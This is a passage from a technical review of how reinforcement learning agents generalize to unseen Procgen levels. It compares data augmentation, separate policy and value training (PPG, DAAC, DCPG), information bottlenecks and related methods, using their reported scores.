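G_π = KL[ π(a|s) | π(a|f(s)) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. If the policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on the original and 0.2 and 0.8 on the copy, the penalty is 0.83. If the probabilities on the copy are 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the penalty is 0.03.

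The other penalty compares the critic's predictions:

G_V = ( V(s) − V(f(s)) )².

DrAC then maximizes

J_PPO − α · (G_π + G_V),

with α = 0.1, the best of six values that Raileanu and colleagues tried. For stability, they let the penalties adjust the network only through its outputs on the altered copy. The outputs on the original image serve as a fixed target.

The policy and value penalties both improve DrAC's performance. With the best augmentation for each game, DrAC had a PPO-normalized score of 138.1 on held-out levels, compared with 126.6 with the policy penalty alone and 115.4 with the value penalty alone.

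The penalties repair PPO's objective, but they assume that the alteration changes neither the right action nor the expected return. Raileanu and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail. Flipping an image swaps left and right, so an agent that should run right in the original should run left in the copy, but the penalty pushes it to do the same in both. Removing colour is risky in Heist because the keys are colour-coded.

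### Choosing an alteration during training

The best augmentation for a game is hard to predict. Ninja and Jumper look alike, but colour jitter worked best in Ninja and random convolution in Jumper. The Jumper result also conflicts with RAD's, where random convolution tied with cropping for the lowest score on 200 levels, so the ranking depends on the training method as well as the game. Across all 16 games, Raileanu and colleagues list cropping as best in nine, colour jitter in three, random convolution in two, and flipping and rotation in one each.

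Trying all eight in every game takes eight training runs per game. UCB-DrAC makes the choice within a single run by treating it as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler facing several of them has to balance playing the one that has paid best against trying the others. Before each update, UCB-DrAC picks the alteration f with the highest value of

Q(f) + c · √( log t / N(f) ).

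Q(f) is the average return after the last ten updates that used f, t is the number of updates so far, and N(f) is how many of them used f. The square-root term gives a larger bonus to alterations that UCB-DrAC has used less often. With c = 0.1 and t = 1,000, an alteration with 10 uses gets a bonus of 0.083, and one with 900 uses gets 0.009. Q(f) leaves out older returns because the agent keeps improving, so a return from early in training would make an alteration look worse than it is.

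In Dodgeball, where the alterations differ widely in effect, the bandit settled early on cropping. In Ninja, it took 15 million of the 25 million training steps to settle on colour jitter. Raileanu and colleagues acknowledge a limitation: they assume that a single alteration is best throughout training.

### Scores on all 16 games

Raileanu and colleagues tested these methods on the easy setting, with ten runs per game. The table gives mean PPO-normalized scores. "Best" means the alteration that scored highest on each game's held-out levels.

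| Method | Training levels | Held-out levels | Standard deviation, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 8.5 |
| Rand-FM | 87.6 | 78.0 | 9.0 |
| mixreg | 104.2 | 114.6 | 3.3 |
| RAD, best | 109.1 | 131.3 | 9.4 |
| RAD, bandit's choice | 104.8 | 125.9 | 9.5 |
| DrAC, best | 119.6 | 138.1 | 10.5 |
| DrAC, always crop | 112.8 | 132.7 | 11.0 |
| DrAC, random choice at each update | 99.5 | 103.4 | 7.0 |
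| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 | 8.4 |

A gain of 30 to 40 points over PPO is far too large to be due to chance across ten runs, but chance could explain the 6.8-point gap between RAD and DrAC. If the standard deviations describe the spread between runs, that gap is about one and a half times its standard error, and researchers usually want at least two before they rule out chance.

The scores for individual games weaken the case further. DrAC beat RAD in ten games and lost in six, and Dodgeball alone supplies roughly 5.5 of the 7 points, with 4.3 for DrAC and 2.8 for RAD. (This takes PPO's held-out score in Dodgeball to be 1.7. Raileanu and colleagues print 11.7, but PPO managed only 4.2 on the training levels, and their averages come out right only with 1.7.)

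The runs in which the bandit chose the alteration provide better evidence for the penalties. In those runs, DrAC led RAD by 13.8 points, more than three standard errors. A bandit has to try poor alterations before it can reject them, and the penalties probably limit the harm from those trials.

UCB-DrAC's 1.6-point lead over DrAC with the best augmentation is too small to be meaningful. The tie is still a good result for UCB-DrAC, because its bandit chose augmentations using only returns from training levels, whereas the "best" rows were chosen using test scores. But cropping in every game did almost as well, so it offers most of the gain with little effort.

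Training scores also rose, by 19% for UCB-DrAC, so some of the benefit must come from learning the games better, as it does for wider networks. If augmentation only kept agents from memorizing their levels, training scores should stay the same or fall. UCB-DrAC set a record on Procgen when Raileanu and colleagues released it in June 2020, but other methods had passed it by the time the paper appeared at a conference in 2021.

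### Do the agents ignore the background?

Higher scores don't show that the agents' actions had stopped depending on the background, so Raileanu and colleagues tested this directly. They took images from training levels, replaced the background with one from another Procgen game, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and is also 0 for identical distributions. It averaged 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC.

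They also compared the agents' internal features. For an image from one run through a level, they found the image with the closest features in a run with a different background, then found the closest match to that second image in the first run. If this match was within one step of the original image, it counted as correct. Matches were correct for 20.5% of images with PPO, 24.4% with RAD and 27.7% with UCB-DrAC.

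These results support the view that agents base actions on irrelevant visual details. PPO's choices depend on the background, and augmentation reduces that dependence by only about a third. Even with augmentation, the features usually fail to match the same moment across two backgrounds. The test used scenery from other games, which is stranger than anything in an ordinary held-out level, so it can't show how much of the usual generalization gap comes from backgrounds. An agent that ignores scenery can also still pursue the wrong goal, because crops and colour changes leave CoinRun's coin at the far right.

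### Blended images and random filters

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, argue that crops and colour changes add too little variety, because each altered image stays close to its original. Their method, mixreg, blends two images from the same batch of experience, which will often come from different levels:

s̃ = λ·sᵢ + (1 − λ)·sⱼ,

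with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. It blends the advantages in the same proportion and takes the action from the image with the larger share. If an image with an advantage of +2 makes up 70% of the blend and one with −1 makes up 30%, the blend has an advantage of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1.

DrAC trains the network to give the same output for an image and its augmented copy. Mixreg blends pairs of images and their training signals, which trains the network to change its output gradually from one image to the other and makes the policy and value function smoother. The training signals have to be blended as well as the images. When Wang and colleagues blended only the images, some games showed no improvement over PPO.

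In tests on six games with large generalization gaps, using 500 training levels and three runs, mixreg beat PPO by a wide margin. It kept its advantage with networks two and four times as wide. Cropping, cutout-colour and random convolution did worse than mixreg, and in some games worse than PPO.

This contradicts the 16-game results, where mixreg scored 114.6 and RAD 131.3. Each comparison used a setup that favoured its own conclusion. BigFish, where cropping helps most, was not among the six games. Raileanu and colleagues let RAD use the best alteration for each game. They also cropped differently, adding 12 pixels to every side of the image and then cutting out a patch of the original size, and found that this worked significantly better on Procgen. The cropping method may matter as much as the choice between cropping and blending.

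Rand-FM, the predecessor of random convolution, passes images through a randomly weighted convolutional layer and trains the agent to produce similar features for the original and altered images. Its held-out score of 78.0 is well below PPO's. It scored 1.7 to PPO's 7.7 in BossFight, but its 9.3 in CoinRun beat PPO's 8.5 and was the best result of any method in the comparison. Raileanu and colleagues used settings that Rand-FM's creators had chosen for CoinRun, so better settings might have helped in the other games. Still, the results resemble those of RAD's random convolution, which helped with unfamiliar CoinRun themes but failed on BigFish and StarPilot.

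### Data from a world model

All these methods alter images the agent has already seen. More recent work generates new experience with a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. The agent can then train on the predicted episodes.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024), in *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?*, took their inspiration from the hypothesis that dreams keep the human brain from overfitting to daily life. Their agent first plays 1 million real steps on 200 levels, and the world model learns from that experience. The agent then continues training with PPO on imagined episodes that start from random states. About once per episode, the method distorts the world model's internal state in one of three ways:

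- It replaces part of the state with random values.
- It adjusts the state to excite the last convolutional layer of the image encoder, which produces hallucinated patterns.
- It adjusts the state to change the critic's prediction as much as possible, which can make a goal or an obstacle appear or vanish.

DrAC requires alterations that leave the expected return unchanged, so it can only train an agent to ignore those alterations. The last distortion violates this requirement. It adds an obstacle, which gives the agent a new situation to deal with and is closer to adding levels.

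Franceschelli and Musolesi tested four games and found that the distorted episodes led to better generalization than ordinary imagined episodes or further training on the recorded experience, but only in the games with sparse rewards. They used a twenty-fifth of the usual number of real steps, so their scores are not comparable with those of RAD or DrAC.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) goes further and trains without live play. Its world model learns from a fixed set of 1 million recorded steps per game, again from 200 levels. The recordings mix random, middling and expert play. Training the world model takes about 10 hours on one consumer graphics card. The agent then learns entirely from episodes the model generates and is tested on unseen levels. The games include CoinRun, Ninja, Jumper, Maze and CaveFlyer, where earlier methods for learning from recordings had done badly.

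A world model could in principle supply the new layouts that cropping and recolouring can't, which should matter in games like Jumper and Maze. But the model is trained on only 200 levels and may overfit to them as an agent does. *Imagined Autocurricula* compares its method with others that learn from recordings, such as imitating the recorded actions, so it remains unknown whether generated episodes help more than random cropping.

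## Separate training of policy and value as the remedy: PPG and DAAC

Unlike data augmentation, which changes the images an agent trains on, another group of remedies changes how the policy and the value function learn from those images. These remedies target the network that the two share in standard PPO.

Researchers have proposed two reasons why sharing a network between policy and value might do harm. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, argue that the policy and value objectives interfere with each other and slow learning. Raileanu and Fergus argue that predicting values requires features that identify individual levels, and that the policy then overfits to those features. Interference should hurt an agent on any level, whereas overfitting to level-specific features should hurt it mainly on new ones.

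### Phasic policy gradient

When the policy and value function share a network, researchers must choose how much weight to give value errors relative to the policy objective, and a poor choice lets one objective dominate the other. Both objectives must also train on the same data for the same number of passes, even if one could benefit from more.

Cobbe and colleagues tried the obvious fix on Procgen, giving PPO two unconnected networks. The agents did far worse than with a shared network, and in many games they made no visible progress. Raileanu and Fergus explain that the policy objective gives a sparse and noisy training signal, while value errors give a denser and steadier one. Much of what a shared network learns about the images therefore comes from predicting values.

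Phasic policy gradient, or PPG, keeps the networks separate but periodically transfers features from value prediction to the policy. The policy network gets an extra output, the auxiliary value head, which predicts the return. This head exists only to shape the policy network's features, and the agent never uses its predictions. With the default settings, one cycle of training runs like this:

1. The current policy plays one round of the game, and PPG computes advantages and value targets as PPO does.
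2. The policy network makes one pass over this experience with PPO's clipped objective. The value network makes one pass of its own, minimizing ½ · (V(s) − V_target)².
3. PPG stores the images and value targets, discards nothing yet, and repeats the first two steps until it has 32 rounds of experience. This is the policy phase.
4. It records the action probabilities that the policy now gives for every stored image.
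5. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network makes six passes over all the stored data, and the value network trains on the same data.

The loss for the policy network in the auxiliary phase is

L_joint = ½ · (V_aux(s) − V_target)² + β · KL[ π_old(·|s), π(·|s) ],

where V_aux is the prediction of the auxiliary head, π_old is the policy recorded in step 4, and β is 1. The first term pulls useful features into the policy network, a transfer known as distillation. The second term uses the KL divergence, as DrAC does, but here it penalizes any change in the policy's behaviour during the phase. The network can thus reorganize its features as long as its action probabilities stay nearly the same.

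In the easy protocol, 32 rounds take about half a million steps, so an agent goes through fewer than 50 auxiliary phases during training.

### How often to reuse the data

Because PPG trains the policy and value function separately, Cobbe and colleagues could vary the amount of training for each. PPO does best with three passes over each round of experience. In PPG, a single policy pass was nearly always best or close to it. The extra passes in PPO therefore seem to help by training the value function rather than the policy.

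More passes in the auxiliary phase generally helped, up to about six. The extra passes could give the policy better features, or they could make the critic more accurate and so make the advantage estimates less noisy. On Procgen, the features appear to matter more. When the researchers moved the value network's extra training from the auxiliary phase to the policy phase, the agents did only slightly worse.

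The researchers tried running the auxiliary phase at intervals from 2 to 32 rounds, and running it too often clearly hurt performance. They suspect that each auxiliary phase disturbs the policy a little despite the penalty.

*PPG Reloaded* (2023) disputes which of these choices matter. It reports that PPG can do equally well with little reuse of value data and frequent distillation, if the penalty on changes in behaviour is strong enough. It attributes PPG's success to that penalty and to the diversity of the data in each auxiliary phase. On this reading, a long interval between auxiliary phases helps because it gives each one more varied data.

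PPG also has a single-network version, in which the value loss updates only the final value layer during the policy phase and the whole network during the auxiliary phase. This version performed almost as well as the two-network version and needed about half as many parameters. The benefit therefore seems to come less from having two networks than from preventing the value loss from changing the layers shared with the policy during the policy phase.

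### Sample efficiency first

Cobbe and colleagues designed PPG to learn faster, not to close the generalization gap. They trained agents for 100 million steps, with three runs per game where feasible, and found that PPG was significantly more sample-efficient than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every game. As Raileanu and Fergus point out, they evaluated the agents only on the training levels, which were drawn from the full range, with no separate test set.

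The first sign that PPG also helps on new levels came from the 2020 NeurIPS competition. Mohanty and colleagues report that the top two teams in the generalization track both used variants of it. One of them, Gamma, also shifted images and covered patches of them during the auxiliary phase, and found that it had to leave a substantial share of the images unaltered to keep the policy stable. The auxiliary phase suits these alterations because its loss contains no probability ratio that they could distort. The competition doesn't show how much of the result came from PPG, since the teams also tuned their settings heavily.

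### Two Ninja levels with the same opening

The argument of Raileanu and Fergus concerns generalization directly. Their example is a pair of levels in Ninja, where the only reward is 10 for reaching the goal. The levels have different backgrounds but open on equivalent scenes, with the ninja, the bombs and the platform in the same arrangement. The right move is also the same in both: go right. But one level is short and takes a trained PPO agent 24 steps, while the other takes 50. With a discount of 0.999 per step, the values of the two opening images are

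10 × 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76 and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51.

The opening scene doesn't show how far away the goal is. A critic that ignored the background would do best by predicting about 9.64 for both images, with an error of about 0.13 on each. A critic that associates the black background with the short level and the blue one with the long level can predict both values correctly. This lowers its error on the training levels but is useless on a new level, where the background colour is unrelated to the length.

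An accurate value function needs more information than a good policy does, which Raileanu and Fergus call the policy-value asymmetry. In a shared network, the policy also has access to the background features that the value function needs, and can learn to depend on them.

A difference of 0.25 in a value of nearly 10 may give the agent little incentive to recognize levels. The incentive is much stronger when the agent reliably solves one level and dies in another, because the values are then close to 10 and 0. So the argument doesn't depend on length alone, though Raileanu and Fergus stress length.

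### DAAC

Their remedy, decoupled advantage actor-critic or DAAC, also uses two networks. It replaces PPG's auxiliary value head with one that predicts the advantage. The policy network maximizes

J_DAAC = J_PPO + α_s · (entropy) − α_a · (A_θ(s, a) − Â)²,

where J_PPO is the clipped policy objective, A_θ is the network's own prediction of the advantage of the action taken, Â is the estimate computed with the help of the value network, and α_a is 0.25. The policy network makes one pass over each round of experience and the value network makes nine. There is no auxiliary phase, and value errors never reach the policy network.

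DAAC predicts the advantage because it compares actions within one state, which should cancel much of the difference between levels. In the Ninja example, suppose that standing still for one step only delays the reward by one step. This lowers the value by 0.1%, so the advantage of standing still is −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one. These advantages differ by less than 0.001, compared with a difference of 0.25 between the values.

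The cancellation is incomplete. A move that kills the ninja leads to a return of 0, so its advantage is −9.76 in one level and −9.51 in the other. Predicting that advantage exactly requires the same knowledge of the level's length as predicting the value. A trained agent seldom makes such moves, which limits the problem. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage should help.

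They tested the parts of DAAC by removing them one at a time, with five runs per game:

- DVAC keeps the two networks but has the policy network predict the value instead of the advantage.
- AAC uses one network for the policy, the value and the advantage.

DAAC did substantially better than DVAC and AAC in most games and about the same in CaveFlyer and Maze. DVAC's result suggests that a separate, well-trained critic is not enough to explain DAAC's gains. AAC's result suggests that predicting the advantage doesn't help much if value errors still reach the policy's features. However, DAAC also beat both variants on the training levels, so some of its gains must come from learning the games better, and the experiment can't show how much comes from reduced overfitting.

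### Signs that critics memorize levels

If a critic recognizes individual levels, its predictions should show this. Raileanu and Fergus tracked the predicted value through single episodes of Ninja, CoinRun, Climber and Jumper. In Ninja, the true value rises steadily as the agent nears the goal. When PPO was trained on 200 levels, its predictions also rose almost linearly, even though a single image often doesn't show how much of the level remains. This pattern disappeared with 10,000 training levels. The value predictions of PPG and DAAC also rose almost linearly, but DAAC's advantage predictions did not.

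An agent that can't see the rest of the level should predict similar values for all opening images. In Climber, Jumper and Ninja, the spread of these predictions over 200 levels generally shrank as the number of training levels grew. Together with the earlier measurements, this is good evidence that a critic trained on few levels recognizes those levels.

It is harder to show that this recognition harms the policy. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO on sets of 200 to 10,000 levels and found that in most games the agents with larger value errors did better on held-out levels. When agents train on a single environment, a more accurate critic usually goes with a better agent. But the agents differed in how many levels they had trained on, and more levels would make values harder to predict and the policy more general even if the policy and value function used separate networks, so the correlation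 fits the theory but gives it little support.

In a more direct test, Raileanu and Fergus took 1,000 images from training levels of Ninja, Jumper and Climber, gave each ten other backgrounds, and measured what changed in the agents. The internal features changed less in DAAC than in PPO or PPG trained on the same number of levels, but the action probabilities showed no significant difference between the methods. Raileanu and Fergus consider the second result inconclusive because several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing, so the probabilities can shift without any change in behaviour. Still, a shared network should in theory make the policy depend on backgrounds, and the test did not find that it does so more than DAAC.

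### PPG and DAAC on all 16 games

Raileanu and Fergus compared the methods on the easy setting, with 200 training levels and ten runs per game. Moon, Lee and Song later repeated the comparison in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, also with ten runs. The table gives PPO-normalized scores from both comparisons. IDAAC is DAAC with an added loss that discourages features showing how far an episode has progressed.

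| Method | Training, original | Held-out, original | Training, rerun | Held-out, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Prioritized level replay | 106.7 | 128.3 | 107.9 | 130.0 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 | 102.6 | 120.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 136.7 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 104.4 | 136.7 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | 99.7 | 129.9 |

In the original comparison, DAAC led PPG by 10.1 points on held-out levels, and PPG led DAAC by 13.5 points on training levels. Both differences are more than three standard errors, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain them. The paper states that DAAC and IDAAC outperform all the baselines on both training and held-out levels, but the claim about training levels is inconsistent with its reported results. PPG had the higher training return in 13 of the 16 games and DAAC in two, and they tied in Miner.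 On held-out levels, DAAC was ahead in 11 games and PPG in five.

Raileanu and Fergus predict this pattern. PPG puts value features into its policy network and does better on levels it has seen, while DAAC keeps them out and does better on new ones. But a smaller gap between training and held-out returns can also come from learning less. In Maze, PPG averaged 9.0 on training levels and 5.1 on held-out ones, and DAAC averaged 6.6 and 5.5. DAAC's gap is 1.1 instead of 3.9, but 2.4 points of that 2.8-point reduction come from its lower training return.

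PPG's result in Climber also looks odd. PPG scored 10.2 on training levels but only 2.8 on held-out levels, half of PPO's 5.6. In the rerun, its held-out return in the same game was 8.1. Substituting that figure would raise PPG's original average by about 6 points and remove more than half of DAAC's lead.

### One setting for every game

The rerun reversed the ranking. PPG beat DAAC by 23.6 points on held-out levels, and DAAC did only slightly better than PPO on training levels. DAAC also did better than IDAAC.

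Moon and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning. They kept each method's settings the same across games, as is customary on Procgen, and found that they needed different settings for different games to reproduce DAAC's published results. But Raileanu and Fergus write that they used a single set of values for their results, which they describe as the best overall, and Moon and colleagues used that same set. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but anyone using DAAC should probably expect the lower scores unless they tune it for each game.

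Much of the fall comes from Plunder, where DAAC's held-out return was 20.7 in the original comparison and 5.6 in the rerun. That drop alone lowers the average by about 18 points. In Miner, the return fell from 8.6 to 4.4. The rerun weakens the claim that DAAC generalizes better than PPG, but it doesn't show that separating the networks is useless, because DAAC still beat PPO in most other games.

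### A delayed critic in a shared network

Moon and colleagues agree that critics memorize, but they draw a different conclusion from it. They asked whether correcting the value prediction for one image also improves the prediction for another. Their measure, called stiffness, is the cosine of the angle between the two corrections:

ρ(s, s′) = g(s) · g(s′) / ( ‖g(s)‖ ‖g(s′)‖ ),

where g(s) is the gradient of the value loss for image s, the direction in which training would change the network's parameters. A stiffness near 1 means that a correction for one image helps with the other. A low stiffness suggests that the network is fitting images one by one. In PPG's value network, stiffness fell in most games as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 200.

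This seems to conflict with the finding that critics memorize less when they train on more levels. But the agents that Raileanu and Fergus studied trained on a different range, 200 levels or more. A critic may be able to memorize a few hundred levels individually but have to find common features when there are thousands. Stiffness is also an indirect measure, since levels that really differ could require different corrections.

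If memorization by the critic is the problem, regularizing the critic should help even in PPG, where it has its own network. Moon and colleagues tested this by lowering the discount factor used for values from 0.999 to 0.995 and, separately, by penalizing large value predictions. Each change raised PPG's score by about 10 points on both training and held-out levels.

The success of the lower discount is hard to reconcile with the Ninja argument. At 0.995 per step, the two opening images would have values of 8.87 and 7.78, a difference of more than 1 instead of 0.25. Training would push the critic harder to learn the length of each level, yet the agents generalized better. Level length is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that value prediction hurts generalization, and it may not even be the main one.

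Both restraints kept the value predictions too low even late in training, so Moon and colleagues looked for one whose effect fades. Their algorithm, delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), alternates between phases as PPG does but uses a single shared network. While the policy learns, a penalty of ½ · (V(s) − V_old(s))² keeps the value predictions close to their old values. After 32 rounds, the value function trains on all the stored data while a divergence penalty keeps the policy close to its old version. The value predictions therefore stay low early in training, because they lag behind the improving policy, but catch up later in most games.

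DCPG scored 184.5 on held-out levels, compared with 160.3 for PPG. A variant with an extra network for computing advantages scored 174.4. Also training the network to recognize valid transitions between images raised DCPG's score to 202.2.

These results are strong evidence against the simplest argument for separate training, that sharing a network is itself the problem, because the best method in the comparison uses a shared network. The results fit better with the idea that value errors do harm when they reach the policy's features too often or come from too little data. The single-network version of PPG had already suggested this.

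### What the two networks learn when separated

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the asymmetry by estimating the mutual information between an agent's features and the identity of the training level. This measures how well one could tell from the features which level the agent is on. When the policy and value networks were separate, the policy features held 20% less of this information than the features of a shared PPO network, and the value features held 35% more.

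This is what Raileanu and Fergus would expect. Value prediction does call for information about the level, and a policy network without that task retains less of it. Garcin and colleagues also prove that level information limits how large the generalization gap can be:

gap ≤ √( (2D² / n) · I(Z; L) ),

where n is the number of training levels, I(Z; L) is the mutual information between the policy's features Z and the level L, and D is twice the largest possible value. In a game with a single reward of 10, D is 20. With 200 levels, I(Z; L) can be at most ln 200 ≈ 5.3, which corresponds to features that identify every level. The gap can then be no larger than √(4 × 5.3) ≈ 4.6. Removing 20% of that information lowers the limit to 4.1. With 10,000 levels the limit is about 0.9 even if the features identify every level.

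The bound gives a precise reason why more levels and less level information should both help. However, it is loose, since PPO's gap in CoinRun is only about 0.8 with 200 levels, so an agent could lose a fifth of its level information without any change in its actual gap. Zero level information is not a sensible target either, because if some levels call for jumping more often than others, features that show when to jump will reveal something about the level.

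PPO with separate policy and value networks also beat shared PPO on training and held-out levels, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters, so greater size doesn't explain the gain. This result conflicts with the earlier finding that PPO with two networks hardly learns on Procgen. Garcin and colleagues gave each network its own optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes, but neither experiment shows whether this explains the conflicting results.

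PPG's success seems to conflict with the asymmetry account, because PPG deliberately trains its policy network to predict values. Garcin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing value information that holds across levels, such as the fact that a nearby enemy lowers the expected return, from information specific to one level, such as the fact that a blue background means a long way to go. When they varied the amount of data in PPG's auxiliary phase, performance improved only with large and diverse batches. A feature that predicts values across many situations is less likely to be specific to one level. *PPG Reloaded* also emphasizes data diversity.

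The findings are less favourable for DAAC. Garcin and colleagues added advantage prediction to the policy networks of PPO, PPG and DCPG and saw no noticeable effect on performance, while data augmentation improved all three. DAAC may therefore outperform DVAC because its policy network does not predict value, and predicting the advantage may add little. This explanation requires that PPO with two networks can learn well without any extra task, and experimental results on that conflict.

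A separate critic still influences the policy, because it supplies the advantages used to train the policy. In PPO with two networks, the policy's features held 37% more information about values than in the shared network, although the value error was never used to train them. Garcin and colleagues found that the critic's advantages steer the agent toward situations whose images contain more information about values, rather than making the policy network extract a larger share of it. In most cases this steering lowered performance. A mistaken critic can also mislead a separate policy, for instance if it learns to value CoinRun's far wall instead of the coin.

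### Agents that act on values alone

Deep Q-learning should be an extreme case for the value-memorization account because it has no policy network. A network predicts the return from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. If value prediction necessarily produces features that fail on new levels, such an agent should generalize badly.

Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning agent on Procgen in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. They combined several value networks with measures to keep overestimation from building up in the predictions. After 25 million steps on 200 easy levels, the agent's mean normalized return on held-out levels was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for PPO. The mean over the middle half of the scores, which reduces the effect of extreme results, was 0.39 compared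 with 0.27. The largest gains were in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, while Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult.

An agent can thus base every action on predicted values and still do better than PPO on new levels. This counts against a strong version of the account, but the two can be reconciled because a Q-learning agent's choice depends only on how it ranks the actions. If a misleading background lowers the predictions for all 15 actions by 0.25, the agent still chooses the same one. The experiment also didn't test memorization. Chen and colleagues compare only held-out returns, so a higher score could reflect better learning of the games as easily as a smaller generalization gap. A direct test would change the background and check whether the ranking of the actions changes.

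## Level-independent features as the remedy, and the case for exploration

Separate training keeps value errors from affecting the policy's features, but the policy network can still learn information about individual levels. A more direct remedy is to train the network to discard that information, because without it the policy can't memorize moves for a particular level. On this view, a good representation of an image keeps whatever the best action depends on, such as the distance to the next saw, and drops whatever identifies the level, such as the colour of the sky.

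Other researchers argue that some games don't allow this separation. In a maze, the best move depends on the layout, and the layout is what distinguishes one maze from another. These researchers want to improve how the agent explores rather than remove level-specific information from its features.

### Hiding the order of events

IDAAC, which extends the two-network method DAAC, removes one kind of level information, namely how far the agent has got through an episode, which an agent can often know only by recognizing the level. Raileanu and Fergus hide this information by training two networks against each other. The encoder E is the part of the policy network that turns an image into features. The discriminator D receives the features of two images from the same episode, sᵢ and sⱼ, and outputs the probability that sᵢ came first. Its loss for each pair is

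L_D = −log D if sᵢ came first, and −log(1 − D) if sⱼ came first.

The encoder learns to make the discriminator uncertain by minimizing

L_E = −½ log D − ½ log(1 − D).

If sᵢ came first and the discriminator gives this a probability of 0.9, the discriminator's loss is only 0.11, but the encoder's is 1.20. The encoder's loss is lowest, at 0.69, when D is 0.5 and the discriminator can only guess. (Raileanu and Fergus print L_D as the sum of both terms, which would also be lowest at 0.5, but they describe it as a loss for predicting the order, so the sum is probably a slip.) The policy network maximizes DAAC's objective minus a multiple of L_E, while the value network trains without this penalty.

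The added loss raised the PPO-normalized score on held-out levels only from 162.3 to 163.7, with standard deviations of about 6 over ten runs. That difference is half a standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. In the later rerun by Moon and colleagues, IDAAC did worse than DAAC. Nearly all of IDAAC's lead over PPO therefore comes from DAAC.

One reason may be that progress through an episode sometimes matters. In BigFish, the player's fish grows during the episode, and its size determines which other fish it can eat. Features that don't show which of two images came first must also omit some information about the fish's size. Raileanu and Fergus expect the loss to help mainly when the agent sees only part of the level, has a goal to reach and faces levels of different lengths.

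### Limiting the amount of information

An information bottleneck doesn't specify what to drop. It penalizes the network for all the information it keeps about an image, so a feature is worth keeping only if it raises the return enough. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, applied this to agents like PPO. For each feature, their network computes a mean and a spread, and then draws the feature's value z at random from that normal distribution. The penalty is

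β · KL[ p(z|s) | N(0, 1) ],

which measures how far the distribution for image s is from a standard normal distribution. A feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on every image costs nothing and carries no information. A feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a divergence of 3.8. Igl and colleagues expected the penalty to matter most early in training, when the agent has seen few situations and misleading coincidences are common.

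The random draws cause more problems in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. An unlucky draw can make the agent walk off a ledge, ending the episode before it sees later rewards. The noise also disturbs the critic's predictions, and it disturbs PPO's probability ratio because the old and new policies use different draws. Selective noise injection therefore switches the noise off while the agent plays and when the critic makes predictions. For the policy update, it mixes gradients computed with and without noise.

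The combined method, IBAC-SNI, beat earlier methods on CoinRun and on a grid world called Multiroom. But when Raileanu and Fergus tested it on all 16 Procgen games, it scored 102.9 on held-out levels, less than one standard error above PPO's 100. This may be because identifying a level takes very little information. Fewer than eight bits are enough to tell 200 levels apart. Even a narrow bottleneck can let those bits through, and they help the agent earn reward on the training levels.

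### Features arranged like a tree

In *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Chamberlain and colleagues (2022) tried to favour useful features through geometry. Each state of a game can lead to several next states, and each of those to several more, so the possible futures form a tree. Background scenery doesn't branch like this. Hyperbolic space is a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with its height, so it can hold a tree in few dimensions with little distortion.

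Cetin and colleagues first measured how tree-like PPO's ordinary features were in four games. In FruitBot and StarPilot, where the generalization gap stayed small, the features became more tree-like throughout training. In BigFish and Dodgeball, they became less tree-like as the agent began to overfit. This fits the hypothesis, but results from four games can't show that the change in geometry caused the overfitting.

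Their method maps the final feature vector v into a ball of radius 1:

v → tanh(‖v‖) · v / ‖v‖.

Vectors of length 1 and 3 are mapped to points at Euclidean distances of 0.76 and 0.995 from the centre, but hyperbolic distances grow without limit toward the edge. A direct implementation learned badly because its gradients were several orders of magnitude too large. Cetin and colleagues stabilized it by limiting how much the earlier layers can stretch their input and by scaling the features according to how many there are. The same limit did not improve a network with ordinary features, which suggests that the geometry itself helps.

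In tests with 200 training levels and five runs, the best version, with 32 features, raised PPO's mean normalized return on held-out levels from 0.35 to 0.47. Random cropping left it at 0.35. Training returns rose by less, from 0.56 to 0.63, so the generalization gap shrank. About a third of the held-out gain came from BigFish, where the return rose from 1.5 to 16.6, and Dodgeball, where it rose from 1.9 to 7.1. Maze improved only from 6.5 to 7.1. Heist improved from 2.9 to 3.6, which is about what an agent gets there without seeing the screen.

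### Two agents that disturb each other

Data augmentation depends on a human's guess about what is irrelevant. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to find this out for themselves. They train two agents at once, each with its own encoder ψ and policy π. The first agent passes its images through both encoders and computes

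D_own = KL[ π₁(·|ψ₁(s)) | π₁(·|ψ₂(s)) ],

D_other = KL[ π₂(·|ψ₂(s)) | π₂(·|ψ₁(s)) ].

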